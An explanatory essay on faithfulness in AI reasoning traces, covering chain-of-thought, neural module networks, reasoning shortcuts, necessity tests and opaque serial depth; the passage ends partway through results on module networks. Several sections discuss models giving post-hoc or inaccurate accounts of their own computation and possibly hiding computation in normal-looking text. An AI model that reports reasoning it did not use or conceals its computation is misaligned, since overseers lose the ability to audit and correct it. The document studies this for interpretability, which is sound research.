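# Causal necessity and semantic correctness of reasoning steps: two ways a reasoning trace can fail, and which tests detect them

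## Two questions to ask of a reasoning step

Many AI systems show a reasoning trace, which is the sequence of intermediate steps between a question and an answer. The steps may be outputs of program parts, sentences or calls to outside tools. For example, a system that answers questions about photographs may mark the objects it located before it counts them, and a language model may write out its arithmetic before it gives a total. Engineers read traces to find out why a system made a mistake, and auditors read them to judge whether it reached a decision on acceptable grounds. Both groups assume that the steps produced the answer and that each step did what its name or wording indicates. Either assumption can fail while the other holds, so a test of one may not detect a failure of the other.

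### Two kinds of trace

A neural module network turns a question into a small program and runs it with learned modules. Each module is a small neural network named for its intended job, such as find, filter or count. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design for questions about images.

The sentence "All the dogs are black" comes from Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. The network has to decide whether the sentence is true of an image, and it does so by running this program:

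`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

Suppose an image shows one black dog and one white dog, and an object detector first proposes boxes around the things in it. The module `find[dogs]` should give a high probability to both boxes that hold dogs and a low probability to the rest. The module `filter[black]` takes those probabilities and should keep the probability high only for the black dog's box. The two `count` modules should output 2 and 1, and `equal` should output False because the numbers differ. The modules' names do not guarantee these outputs. Andreas and colleagues describe the labels as "a notational convenience". Each module acquires its behaviour as a by-product of training the whole network to answer questions.

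Chain-of-thought is text that a language model writes before its final answer and presents as its reasoning. Suppose a model is asked how many pencils are left when someone has 3 boxes of 4 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. The model writes "3 boxes of 4 make 12", then "12 − 5 = 7", and answers 7. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a few worked examples in the prompt lead large models to write such text, and that the largest models tested then solved more than twice as many problems on a benchmark of school mathematics. Wei and colleagues hoped that the text would offer "an interpretable window" into the model and help locate errors in its reasoning, but they said that fully explaining the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

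The two kinds of trace differ in how the steps connect. In the module network, `find` outputs a list of numbers, which the program feeds directly into `filter`. A language model that is about to write 7 can read both the question and its own earlier sentences, so it can use the 12 already written there or multiply 3 by 4 again internally. A bypass is a route by which information reaches the answer without passing through the displayed steps. Module networks can have one too. Andreas and colleagues combined the output of their modules with the prediction of a separate network that reads only the question, partly because the answer can often be guessed from the question. For example, brown is a reasonable guess for the colour of a bear even without a clear look at the image.

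### Dependence and meaning

For a step in either kind of trace, we can ask whether the answer depends on the step and whether its name or wording matches what the step does in the model.

A step is causally necessary under a given intervention, such as changing or removing the step, if that intervention would change the answer. If the answer would stay the same, the step is causally idle under that intervention. The intervention has to be stated because a step can be necessary under one and idle under another. If we delete the sentence about 12 pencils, a capable model may do the multiplication without writing it out and still answer 7. If we instead replace the 12 with 15, the same model may rely on the written number and answer 10.

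Meaning concerns whether a step's name or wording matches what the step computes or contributes in the model. If it does, the step is correctly labelled. A mislabelled step contributes to the answer but does something other than what its name or wording describes. Dependence and meaning combine in four ways.

| | The step does what its name or wording indicates | The step does something else |
|---|---|---|
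| **The answer depends on the step** | The model writes "12" and subtracts 5 from the written number. A written 15 would have led to 10. | `find[dogs]` marks only the black dogs, and the count of black dogs rests on its output. |
| **The answer does not depend on the step** | The model multiplies 3 by 4 and writes "12", but it had already reached 7 by another route. | `find[dogs]` marks patches of grass, and the answer comes from a bypass that reads only the question. |

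The mislabelled `find` module can be hard to notice. In the shorter program `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`, if `find` marks only black dogs, `filter` has nothing left to remove and the total is still right. Subramanian and colleagues show a network in which one module did both jobs, and their measurements show that `find` in ordinary trained networks behaves very differently from what its name describes. In their example, the full program for "All the dogs are black" should also return True if `find` sees only black dogs, because the two counts would be equal. The network correctly answered False, so at least one other module must also have been doing something other than what its name describes.

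Idle steps in a chain-of-thought often come from post-hoc reasoning, which is reasoning text that a model writes after it has effectively settled on its answer. Later sections cover the evidence for post-hoc reasoning. Unlike a module name, a sentence can also indicate how a step contributes to the answer. In "So 7 are left", for example, the word "so" presents the arithmetic as the basis for the answer. The arithmetic may match something the model computed even if "so" misstates its role in producing the answer.

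### Right about the problem and right about the model

People who call a reasoning step correct may mean that it is valid, which is to say true of the problem (3 times 4 is 12), or that it is correctly labelled, which is to say it accurately describes the model's own computation. When a competent model works through an easy problem, its steps are usually correct in both senses, which is probably why people confuse the two.

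They part in an example that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, take from earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the computations inside the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition features with something like a lookup table, which handled the sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had obtained the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. As an account of how to add 36 and 59, every step of that is valid. As an account of what the model did, it leaves out the lookup table altogether. (The model gave this account on request, after the answer, so it is a self-explanation and not a chain-of-thought in the narrow sense, but the two meanings of "correct" separate in the same way.)

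In the reverse case, a model might write "3 boxes of 4 make 15", subtract 5 from 15, and answer 10. The number of pencils is wrong, but the model did use 15 to compute its answer, so the sentence shows an engineer exactly where the error arose. By contrast, in another trace the model gives the long side of a right triangle as 16 when the true length is 13, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and gets the perimeter right. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction. The 16 did not affect the answer, and a reader who followed the written steps literally would have got a different perimeter.

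The two senses are harder to distinguish for modules. If a `find[dogs]` module misses a dog half hidden behind a fence, it has made an error about the image, but its name may still be a fair description of what it does. If it leaves out every dog that is not black, its name is wrong. A single missing box on a single image is not enough to tell which problem the module has.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) makes a related distinction for language models that solve synthetic arithmetic problems. It separates a trace's causal role (whether it is useful computation for producing an answer) from its validity (whether it is a correct derivation of that answer). A trace that is both useful and valid could still contribute to the answer in a way that its sentences do not describe.

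### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most of the literature discusses all of this under the word "faithfulness". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation of a model faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. For example, a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations learns to produce what people find convincing, but nothing ties its output to the computation it purports to explain. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

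Jacovi and Goldberg give two warnings that apply to testing a trace. People cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the interpretation. Gold labels, meaning human-provided right answers for what a step should contain, are also unsuitable because they reflect what people expect the model to do, whereas a good interpretation has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against a yes-or-no verdict. Any interpretation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find some input where the two differ. It is more useful to establish how faithful an interpretation is for a given task or kind of input.

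The definition leaves open what counts as "the reasoning process", so the phrase can cover both dependence and meaning. Work on module networks exposed this ambiguity. Researchers had regarded the program as a faithful account because it describes the flow of computation exactly, but Subramanian and colleagues called the same kind of program unfaithful whenever a module's behaviour did not match its name. In a second paper from 2020, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg explain the disagreement by separating causal attribution, the chain of events that led to the decision, from social attribution, the intentions and human-like behaviour that a reader infers from it. On their account, the program describes the causal chain correctly, but readers are likely to draw the wrong inference from the module names.

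Jacovi and Goldberg's main case is a text classifier in two parts. A selector highlights some words of a document, and a predictor assigns a class after seeing only those words, so the answer must depend on the highlight. But the selector could make the decision itself and signal it through the positions of the highlighted words rather than the words themselves. To see whether positions carried such information, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to guess the system's decisions from the pattern of highlighting alone. On a set of news articles with four topics, it reached 41.4 percent accuracy for one system, against 25 percent by chance. They note that this does not prove the predictor used the signal, only that nothing in the design prevents it. The design therefore guarantees that the answer depends on the highlight, but not that it depends on what the highlighted words mean.

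Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, report that there is still no consensus on what faithful reasoning is, and they formalise two candidate definitions for written arithmetic. Their task has the same form as the pencil problem: a prompt *a* × *b* − *c*, a reasoning step *d* − *c*, and a solution *o*. Under the first definition, a trace is consistent if *d* equals *a* × *b* and *o* equals *d* − *c*. The second is based on how the model responds when an experimenter overwrites *d*. A perfect stepwise reasoner computes *o* from the written step regardless of the prompt, while a perfect skip-step reasoner computes *o* from the prompt regardless of the written step. If the experimenter changes 12 to 20 in the pencil problem, a stepwise model answers 15 and a skip-step model still answers 7. Without that change, both models write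 "12 − 5" and then 7, so a consistency check scores them the same.

Published figures also depend on the definition chosen. Some experiments put a hint about the answer in the prompt and check whether the chain-of-thought acknowledges it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares grading by a text-matching program, which looks for any mention of the hint, with grading by a language model, which judges whether the hint was a reason for the conclusion. The paper treats faithfulness as several related constructs and advises against directly comparing numbers from studies that graded differently.

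Barez and colleagues (2025) define a faithful chain-of-thought by three criteria. It is procedurally sound, meaning that it follows proper standards of reasoning; causally relevant, meaning that replacing a step with its negation would change the answer; and complete, meaning that it discloses all the relevant causes. The soundness criterion makes validity part of faithfulness, so the model that wrote 15, used 15 and answered 10 counts as unfaithful, although its trace accurately reported its mistake. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) largely fix this in a revision under the same title. They add causal dependence of the conclusion on the reasoning as a separate criterion, and they say that soundness is not strictly required because a model can itself reason incorrectly. But they also call all four criteria jointly necessary, which is hard to reconcile with that concession. Neither list covers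 the mislabelled step. A `find` module that returns only black dogs is still causally relevant, because the answer depends on it. The revision comes closest to covering this case in its summary, which requires an explanation to describe correctly how the important factors relate to one another.

### What is at stake for someone who reads traces

An engineer who trusts an idle step will repair something that has no effect. If the model reached its answer by a bypass, correcting "15" to "12" in the trace leaves the answer unchanged. Repairing a mislabelled step also wastes effort, because the change has a different effect from the one its name suggests. Subramanian and colleagues note that once `find` has absorbed part of the work of `filter`, it is hard to tell which module caused a wrong answer. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies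 the cyclist as a static sign. The car's written reasoning reads "no obstacles ahead", and the engineers try to debug the wrong failure.

Auditors face the same risk with less opportunity to experiment. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought and estimated that 217 of them rely on the trace being a faithful account of the model's computation, either for a method or for a safety argument. Among the papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so. People affected by a decision may also read the trace and want to contest the decision by pointing to a faulty step. If that step was idle, they can show that it is wrong and the system will still return the same decision.

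## Theory: why training on correct answers secures neither property

Developers often train reasoning systems on questions paired with correct answers, because annotating every intermediate step is expensive. This training rewards only the answer. The routes by which information can reach the answer largely determine whether it depends on the steps, and the number of different sets of steps that lead to the same answers determines whether the steps mean what their labels indicate. A designer can work out much about both before training.

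### Two causal diagrams

In these diagrams an arrow means that one thing directly influences another, and "question" includes any image or passage that comes with it.

```
No bypass:    question ───> steps ───> answer

Bypass:       question ───> steps ───> answer
                 │                       ▲
                 └───────────────────────┘
```

A system that passes only module outputs to a fixed piece of arithmetic has the first shape. A language model has the second, since it can reread the question while it writes the answer.

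Without a bypass, the answer is a function of the steps. If the system answers two questions differently, its steps must differ too, and copying all the steps from the first question to the second would change the second answer to match the first. The steps as a whole are therefore causally necessary under that intervention, but each individual step may not be, since a program could compute five intermediate values and use only four.

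The first diagram does not determine what the steps mean. One part of the system, *f*, produces the steps, and another, *g*, turns them into an answer. If *f* applies a reversible code, such as swapping the labels "dog" and "cat" throughout, and *g* undoes it, every answer stays the same. So when training shapes both parts, correct answers do not favor the code that matches the labels over any other reversible code. A designer can rule out many of these codes by fixing *g* in advance, for instance as ordinary addition, but some wrong readings remain possible.

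### Dogs, bits and digits

Suppose an image shows three dogs, two of them black, and the program is `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`, where `filter` and `count` do exactly what their names indicate.

| `find[dogs]` returns | `filter[black]` passes on | `count` gives |
|---|---|---|
| all three dogs | the two black dogs | 2 |
| only the two black dogs | the same two dogs | 2 |

The answer is right in both rows, so training on it does not correct `find`. In Subramanian and colleagues' network, `find` could behave as in the second row because a transformer processes the whole sentence before the modules run, so the internal vector for "dogs" can also carry information about "black". The two counts in "All the dogs are black" would expose a `find` module that always returned only black dogs, but the vector for "dogs" varies with the sentence, so `find` may behave differently in that one.

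Suppose a network learns to read images of two handwritten bits, and a fixed rule then computes the exclusive-or (XOR) of its readings, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. If the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, all the answers are still right, because flipping both bits does not change whether they differ. More data cannot help, because there are only four pairs of bits and the flipped reading gives the right answer on all of them.

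A network that receives both images at once could output (0, 0) whenever the images' bits agree and (0, 1) whenever they differ. It would then have solved the whole problem before the XOR rule is applied, because its second output bit is already the answer. The first output bit is always 0, so it carries no information about the image. Yet if an experimenter changed it to 1, the rule would give the opposite answer, so the first bit is causally necessary under this intervention.

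With addition, the ambiguity depends on which sums appear in training. Suppose one network reads each digit image separately, and the training set contains only 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the digits it outputs for images of 2, 3 and 4. Correct answers require *a* + *b* = 5 and *a* + *c* = 6, and six assignments of the digits 0 to 9 satisfy both.

| Image of 2 read as | Image of 3 read as | Image of 4 read as |
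|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| **2** | **3** | **4** |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the example 2 + 2 = 4 requires 2*a* = 4, which leaves only the intended row. More images of the first two sums could not rule out the other rows, however many were added.

### Reasoning shortcuts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory of this kind of ambiguity. It studies neuro-symbolic predictors, in which a neural network extracts named concepts from raw input and a reasoning component applies known rules to them. The rules are given in advance, and training normally supplies only the final labels. A reasoning shortcut is a way of assigning concepts that maximises the likelihood of the training labels but does not match the true concepts. This definition excludes errors that better optimisation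 would remove.

Their example is a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A model that classifies pedestrians as red lights still stops whenever it should. But if engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians during emergencies.

To count shortcuts, let *g* now stand for a combination of true concepts, and let α be a map from true combinations to reported ones. Let β be the rule that turns a combination into a label. The number of deterministic shortcuts is

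```
number of maps α such that β(α(g)) = β(g)
for every combination g in the training data, minus 1
```

The subtraction removes the intended map, which assigns every concept its correct value. The formula assumes that the input determines the true concepts and that each combination of concepts has exactly one label. For two-bit XOR there are 4 combinations and therefore 4⁴ = 256 maps. A map fits if it preserves whether the two bits are equal. This leaves 2 choices for each combination, so 2⁴ = 16 maps fit, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If a single network has to read each bit separately, only the intended map and the map that flips both bits fit.

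The formula also shows that a designer can intervene on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training objective, and the architecture, which limits the maps the network can learn. Marconato and colleagues analyse four remedies that reduce the count. For the two sums above, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Remedy | What the developer adds | Assignments that still fit |
|---|---|---|
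| None | Nothing; the network reads both images jointly | 42 |
| Disentanglement | The same network reads each image separately | 6 |
| Disentanglement and reconstruction | The model must also be able to redraw each image from its reported digit | 5 |
| Disentanglement and multi-task learning | The model must also predict the products, 6 and 8 | 1 |
| Disentanglement and concept supervision | The correct label for images of 2 | 1 |

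Reconstruction removes only the row that maps both 2 and 4 to 3, because a 3 would not determine which image a decoder should draw. The other wrong readings keep the digits distinct, so a decoder can still recover the images.

Marconato and colleagues tested the theory on three systems that combine learning and rules in different ways. DeepProbLog uses probabilistic logic to derive labels from concepts, Logic Tensor Networks use a logic with degrees of truth, and the Semantic Loss penalises a network for outputs that break the rules. The researchers gave each system every possible combination of concepts and kept only runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly. On XOR with three bits, all of these runs had learned a shortcut. On sums of two digits, between 82.9 and 100 percent had, depending on the system. Disentanglement reduced all these figures to zero. The XOR result depends on the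 number of bits, because a shared reader can flip two bits without changing the parity, but flipping all three changes it.

Disentanglement was not enough when the training set lacked some combinations of digits. In one experiment, the training set held 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, 8 with only even digits and 8 with only odd ones. DeepProbLog scored 85.1 on the labels and 0.1 on the digits (F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100 here). Logic Tensor Networks and the Semantic Loss scored above 98 on the labels and below 1 on the digits. No single remedy repaired all three systems. Combining reconstruction, concept supervision and a penalty that encouraged varied concepts raised the digit score to 96.2 for DeepProbLog and 98.5 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 47.2 for the Semantic Loss. A remedy that provably reduces the number of unintended solutions may therefore still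 leave some, and training may still fail to find the intended one.

The pattern also appeared in real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the car's actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Concept supervision raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2, so a developer who selected models by action score would have chosen the one with worse concepts.

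*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem about when training on correct answers is enough to learn the true concepts. If there are no deterministic shortcuts, any model that reaches maximum likelihood has learned them. The theorem requires a reasoning component in which splitting probability between two concept combinations that imply different labels never yields a more confident label than putting all the probability on one of them. Probabilistic logic and some versions of fuzzy logic meet this condition.

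The same overview describes a simple test for systems in which one network reads every input. A rule passes if putting the same value in every position gives a different answer for each value. Addition passes because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 all differ, which is also why the example 2 + 2 = 4 was so informative. XOR fails because 0 with 0 and 1 with 1 both give 0. When a rule passes and the training data can include such repeated values, driving the error on answers towards zero also drives the error on concepts towards zero.

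Training a network on both the sum and the product of two digits does not guarantee that it reads the digits as intended. The 2025 overview states that asking for both leaves only the intended reading in its example with two training pairs, (4, 5) and (3, 2). But a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 still gets both sums and both products right. In the table above, the products rule out unintended readings only because the digit 2 occurs in both training pairs.

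*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) automates this check. It treats the reported concepts as unknowns and the training examples as constraints, then searches for a second solution. Suppose four network outputs must take the values 0 to 3, each once, and the only other constraints are that the first and last sum to 3 and the middle two sum to 3. Eight assignments satisfy these constraints. The procedure finds such alternatives and adds constraints until only the intended assignment remains.

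They also prove that a quick check for shortcuts, testing whether exchanging two concept values ever turns one valid assignment into another, can miss some, because a longer cycle of exchanges may do so even when no single exchange does. Deciding whether any shortcut exists is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large problems. The analysis applies only to systems with explicit rules.

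Neural module networks and language models fall outside that class, because training also shapes the parts that use the steps. In the overview, Marconato and colleagues define a joint reasoning shortcut as a case where a system learns wrong concepts, wrong rules or both, but still gives the right labels. These can far outnumber ordinary shortcuts. Concept supervision is also less effective against them, since a system can learn every concept correctly and still combine the concepts by the wrong rule. Whether language models have reasoning shortcuts in this strict sense is an open question, and Marconato and colleagues expect that answering it will require extending the theory.

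### What changes with a bypass

The counting theory assumes that the label is computed from the concepts, which fails when the model has a bypass. Suppose that in the training data the correct steps *s* always follow from the question *x*, so that *s* = *f*(*x*). One model computes the answer from the written steps, as *g*(*s*). Another does not use them and computes *g*(*f*(*x*)) directly from the question. The two models give the same answer on every training example, so they have the same training loss, however much data of this kind the developer collects. They differ only if someone supplies steps that do not follow from the question. Wang and colleagues' stepwise and skip-step reasoners, introduced above, are these two models.

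Training a language model on the steps as well as the answers does not ensure that its answers depend on the steps. The loss has one term for writing the correct steps and another for giving the correct answer after them. A model can minimise the first by learning to write correct arithmetic and the second by learning to answer directly from the question. Neither term measures whether the arithmetic influenced the answer. In practice, using the written steps may be easier to learn than answering directly, so training may well favour it, but this depends on the learning process and has to be tested experimentally.

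A system that appears to have no bypass can also contain one. The Semantic Loss uses the rules during training but predicts labels with a neural network at test time, so its reported concepts need not determine its answer. Subramanian and colleagues describe a `count` module that receives the visual features of the boxes along with the probabilities from earlier modules, and can therefore learn to do part of the work of `find` and `filter`. A simpler `count` that only adds the probabilities cannot do this, but it makes other mistakes. For example, it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5 percent each as one object.

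Their system for questions about text had a more obvious bypass, a module called `extract-answer` that predicts the answer directly from the passage. When the system uses this module for a training question, the more interpretable modules receive no training from that question. A bypass can therefore affect whether the other modules learn their intended functions, as well as whether the answer depends on them.

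### Necessity as a counterfactual

Since a low training loss does not reveal which route a model uses, a test of dependence has to compare what happened with what would have happened after a change. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapt a definition by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For a step *s*ₜ in a trace that led to the correct answer, the probability of necessity is

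```
PN = P( A[do(s_<t, s̄_t, s'_>t)] ≠ y  |  A = y, S, q )
```

Here *q* is the question, *S* the original trace, *A* the model's answer and *y* the correct one. The experimenter keeps the steps before position *t*, *s*_<t, and replaces step *t* with a corrupted version, s̄_t. The model then writes new later steps, s'_>t, that follow from the altered trace. The word "do" indicates that the experimenter imposed the new trace, rather than the model producing it on its own. PN is the probability that the answer would have been wrong after the replacement, given that it was originally right.

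In the pencil problem, an experimenter could replace "3 boxes of 4 make 12" with "3 boxes of 4 make 15" and let the model continue ten times. If seven continuations end in a wrong answer, the estimated PN is 0.7. This estimate depends on the corruption chosen and on how the trace is continued. If the experimenter instead kept the later line "12 − 5 = 7", the model would probably answer 7 every time.

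Yu and colleagues pair necessity with sufficiency, the probability that supplying the trace would have turned a wrong answer into a right one. They aim to shorten traces, and their procedure differs from the formula in ways that matter for finding out which steps a model used. They first check that the full trace gives the right answer. For each step, they then generate several alternative continuations, which must differ in content from the original, and a second model judges whether each one is coherent and logically sound. The step's score is one minus the average of these judgments, and they discard steps that score below a threshold. In some versions, a different, stronger model writes the continuations.

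A step therefore scores low when a good solution exists without it, whether or not the original model relied on it. That is the right criterion for shortening traces. On a benchmark of school mathematics, one version of the procedure cut the average trace from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90 to 97 percent. Most of the steps were dispensable, but the model may still have relied on them when it wrote its original answers.

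The formula also applies only to correct answers. An engineer who wants to know which step caused a mistake would have to replace *y* with the model's actual answer and ask whether changing the step would have changed that answer.

### Steps that were used but test as unnecessary

If the written 12 is removed, the model can redo the multiplication internally and still answer 7. The step then appears causally idle in the test, even if the model originally read the 12 and computed its answer from it. Philosophers of causation call such cases overdetermination. The outcome has more than one sufficient cause, or a backup that would have produced it anyway, so removing one cause does not change the outcome.

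Letting the model rewrite the later steps gives it even more chances to recover. After reading "3 boxes of 4 make 15", a careful model may write that this is wrong, correct it to 12 and continue. If it does so every time, PN is zero, even though its answer normally depends on the written value. PN is also zero for a model that never reads its own steps, so the score does not distinguish the two. This problem is likely to grow with ability, since more capable models are better at noticing and fixing corrupted steps.

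Repetition within the trace has a similar effect. If a trace gives the number 12 in two places, deleting either mention may leave the answer unchanged, even though deleting both changes it. A researcher who tests the steps one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

There are ways to reduce the ambiguity, but each has a drawback. An experimenter can remove several steps together, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with the length of the trace. An experimenter can also remove the step and hide the numbers 3 and 4 in the question while the model writes its answer, which prevents recomputation. A wrong answer then shows that the model needs at least one of the two, the question's numbers or the step, but not which it would have used with both in view. A third option is to change the written 12 and check whether the answer changes to match, which would show that the model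 read the new value. A later section covers this implied-answer test.

A high PN is also ambiguous, because the corrupted step may simply have confused the model into an error, as any odd sentence in the same place might have done. Even when the model does rely on the original step, a high PN does not show that it relies on what the step means. The constant bit in the XOR example, for instance, would have a PN of 1.

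### When written steps have to matter

The number of layers in a model limits how much it can recompute. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, produces each token (a word or piece of a word) by passing information through a fixed number of layers. It can do many operations in parallel, but only a limited number in sequence. To continue a longer calculation, it has to write tokens and read them back. Information can still pass directly from the question to the answer, but that path has too few layers to complete the whole calculation.

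Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make this limit measurable in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They describe the model's computation as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and mark some points in it as interpretable, such as the written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between these points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Restricting the circuit's size rules out a table of every possible question and answer.

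Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because a circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a tiny network with two hidden layers of four units each. Its layers contribute 2, 4 and 3 operations in sequence, for a depth of 9. For Google's language model Gemma 3 27B, they obtain a bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the text therefore adds only 20 operations, and the bound at the model's maximum length is 11,662.

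Changes in architecture can matter far more. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from each token to the next, so its depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. If a model feeds an uninterpretable internal state back into itself instead of written tokens, the depth is multiplied by the number of times it does this. With a persistent memory of uninterpretable data, the depth has no fixed bound, because the model can continue a hidden computation from one use to the next.

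If a task requires more sequential operations than the opaque depth allows, no model with that architecture can solve it in general without writing intermediate results. This guarantee is narrow. The pencil problem needs only two arithmetic operations, so a bound in the thousands does not force a model to write anything. For harder tasks, researchers seldom know how much sequential work is unavoidable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite planning in uncertain environments as a problem that low-depth circuits cannot solve, but only if widely believed conjectures in complexity theory hold. A model might also answer a particular case by recognising a familiar question or guessing, without doing the work that the task requires in general. Even where the limit applies, it means only that some sentences in the trace must carry the computation, and others may contribute nothing to it.

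The limit also doesn't determine what the sentences mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have to decide which points count as interpretable before they can calculate anything, and they acknowledge that no precise definition exists. This choice can greatly change the result. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares a conventional Gemma 4 model with one that generates text by diffusion, refining many tokens together over repeated rounds. The diffusion model's limit is 28.6 times as large as the conventional model's if the diffusion model's bottleneck counts as uninterpretable, but 1.1 times as large if it counts as interpretable.

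Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, decide whether written tokens count as a break in the opaque computation by looking at how the model was built. The tokens count if the model first learned to produce them by imitating human-understandable material, if it has no extra kinds of output, and if nobody has modified it to treat them as another type of data. The opaque serial depth can therefore be calculated before training begins. Across models with publicly available weights, they find that this depth has grown slowly and mostly follows the number of layers. They also report a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

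Under this definition, ordinary later training leaves the measure unchanged, even if it makes the reasoning text illegible. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want to measure architecture, and they recommend also testing directly whether people can monitor the text. A low value therefore indicates a limit on how much sequential work a model can do without writing, but it is weak evidence of whether a reader would understand what the model wrote.

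Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict human writing should use words much as people do, because that makes its predictions accurate. They add that this argument weakens as training puts more weight on solving problems, and that transformers can in principle hide computation in text that looks normal. They also note that even a readable token shows only part of the computation at one point and does not explain the procedure.

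A reasoning step can be causally necessary even when its literal meaning is wrong. Suppose a model swaps the digits 2 and 3 in the intermediate results of a long calculation, reverses the swap whenever it reads them, and writes its final answer normally. If the calculation is far too long to do without the written results, the model depends on them completely. Its opaque serial depth could be almost the same as that of a model that writes the digits normally, but an auditor who took the intermediate results at face value would misread every one that contained a 2 or a 3.

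## Checking module outputs against human annotations

The counting arguments show that wrong readings of the steps can fit the training answers, but not how often trained networks learn one. A gold-label check can measure this by having people write down what each module should output on a set of examples and using a program to compare the network's outputs with those labels. Before 2020, researchers mostly judged module outputs by looking at a few examples. Subramanian and colleagues measured them systematically in two networks, one for images and one for text.

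### Two networks and their programs

The image network predicts whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs from the NLVR2 dataset. An object detector proposes 36 boxes in each photograph. The transformer LXMERT then processes the boxes and the sentence together and produces a vector for each box and each word. Each vector can carry information about all the other boxes and words. Four kinds of learned module select boxes by giving each box a probability. `find` locates objects, `filter` keeps those with some property, `with-relation` keeps those that stand in a given relation to other objects, and `relocate` moves from one object to a related one, for example from a dog to its tongue. Some versions of `count` also have learned parameters, while most of the other modules, such as `equal`, do fixed arithmetic.

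Subramanian and colleagues gave the network a program for each sentence, generated automatically from step-by-step breakdowns written by crowdworkers. Each program also specifies which words a module should use. Because the network does not choose the program, a wrong module output cannot result from choosing the wrong one. Experts drew the correct boxes for the four box-selecting modules in 536 examples from outside the training set.

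The text network answers questions about passages from DROP, a dataset of football reports and historical accounts whose questions call for counting, sorting or arithmetic. Its modules typically output attention, a set of weights, one for each word of the passage, that sum to 1. For "How many field goals were scored?", `find[field goals]` should spread its attention over every mention of a field goal. The network normally writes its own programs, which it learns to do partly from 4,000 training questions with programs attached. For the check, the researchers supplied the correct programs for 215 questions and marked the text each module should select.

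### How the scores work

The detector's boxes rarely coincide exactly with the ones the experts drew, so the researchers count two boxes as a match when the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. They count a box as selected when the module gives it a probability above 0.5. Precision is the share of selected boxes that match an expert's box. Recall is the share of the experts' boxes that match a selected box. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

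Suppose a photograph shows three dogs and `find[dogs]` selects five boxes. Three boxes match a dog, but two of those three surround the same dog, so precision is 3/5, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 0.63. The final score is an average over all examples. Even a perfect module could not reach 1 because the detector sometimes proposes no suitable box. Subramanian and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 0.89.

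The score for text is close to a standard measure called cross-entropy, and lower is better:

```
score = − [ log(a_1) + log(a_2) + ... + log(a_N) ]

a_i = total attention the module puts on the i-th correct span
```

If a passage contains three touchdowns, a module that puts a third of its attention on each one scores 3.3 (using natural logarithms). A module that puts 98 percent on the longest touchdown and 1 percent on each of the others scores 9.2. Even an ideal module scores 0 only when there is a single correct span, so the scores are more useful for comparing networks on the same questions than for judging one network alone.

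### Where the image modules went wrong

| Image network | Accuracy (%) | F1, all modules | F1, `find` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Adding counter | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Graph counter | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Graph counter, isolated words | 67.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Graph counter, pretraining | 69.6 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
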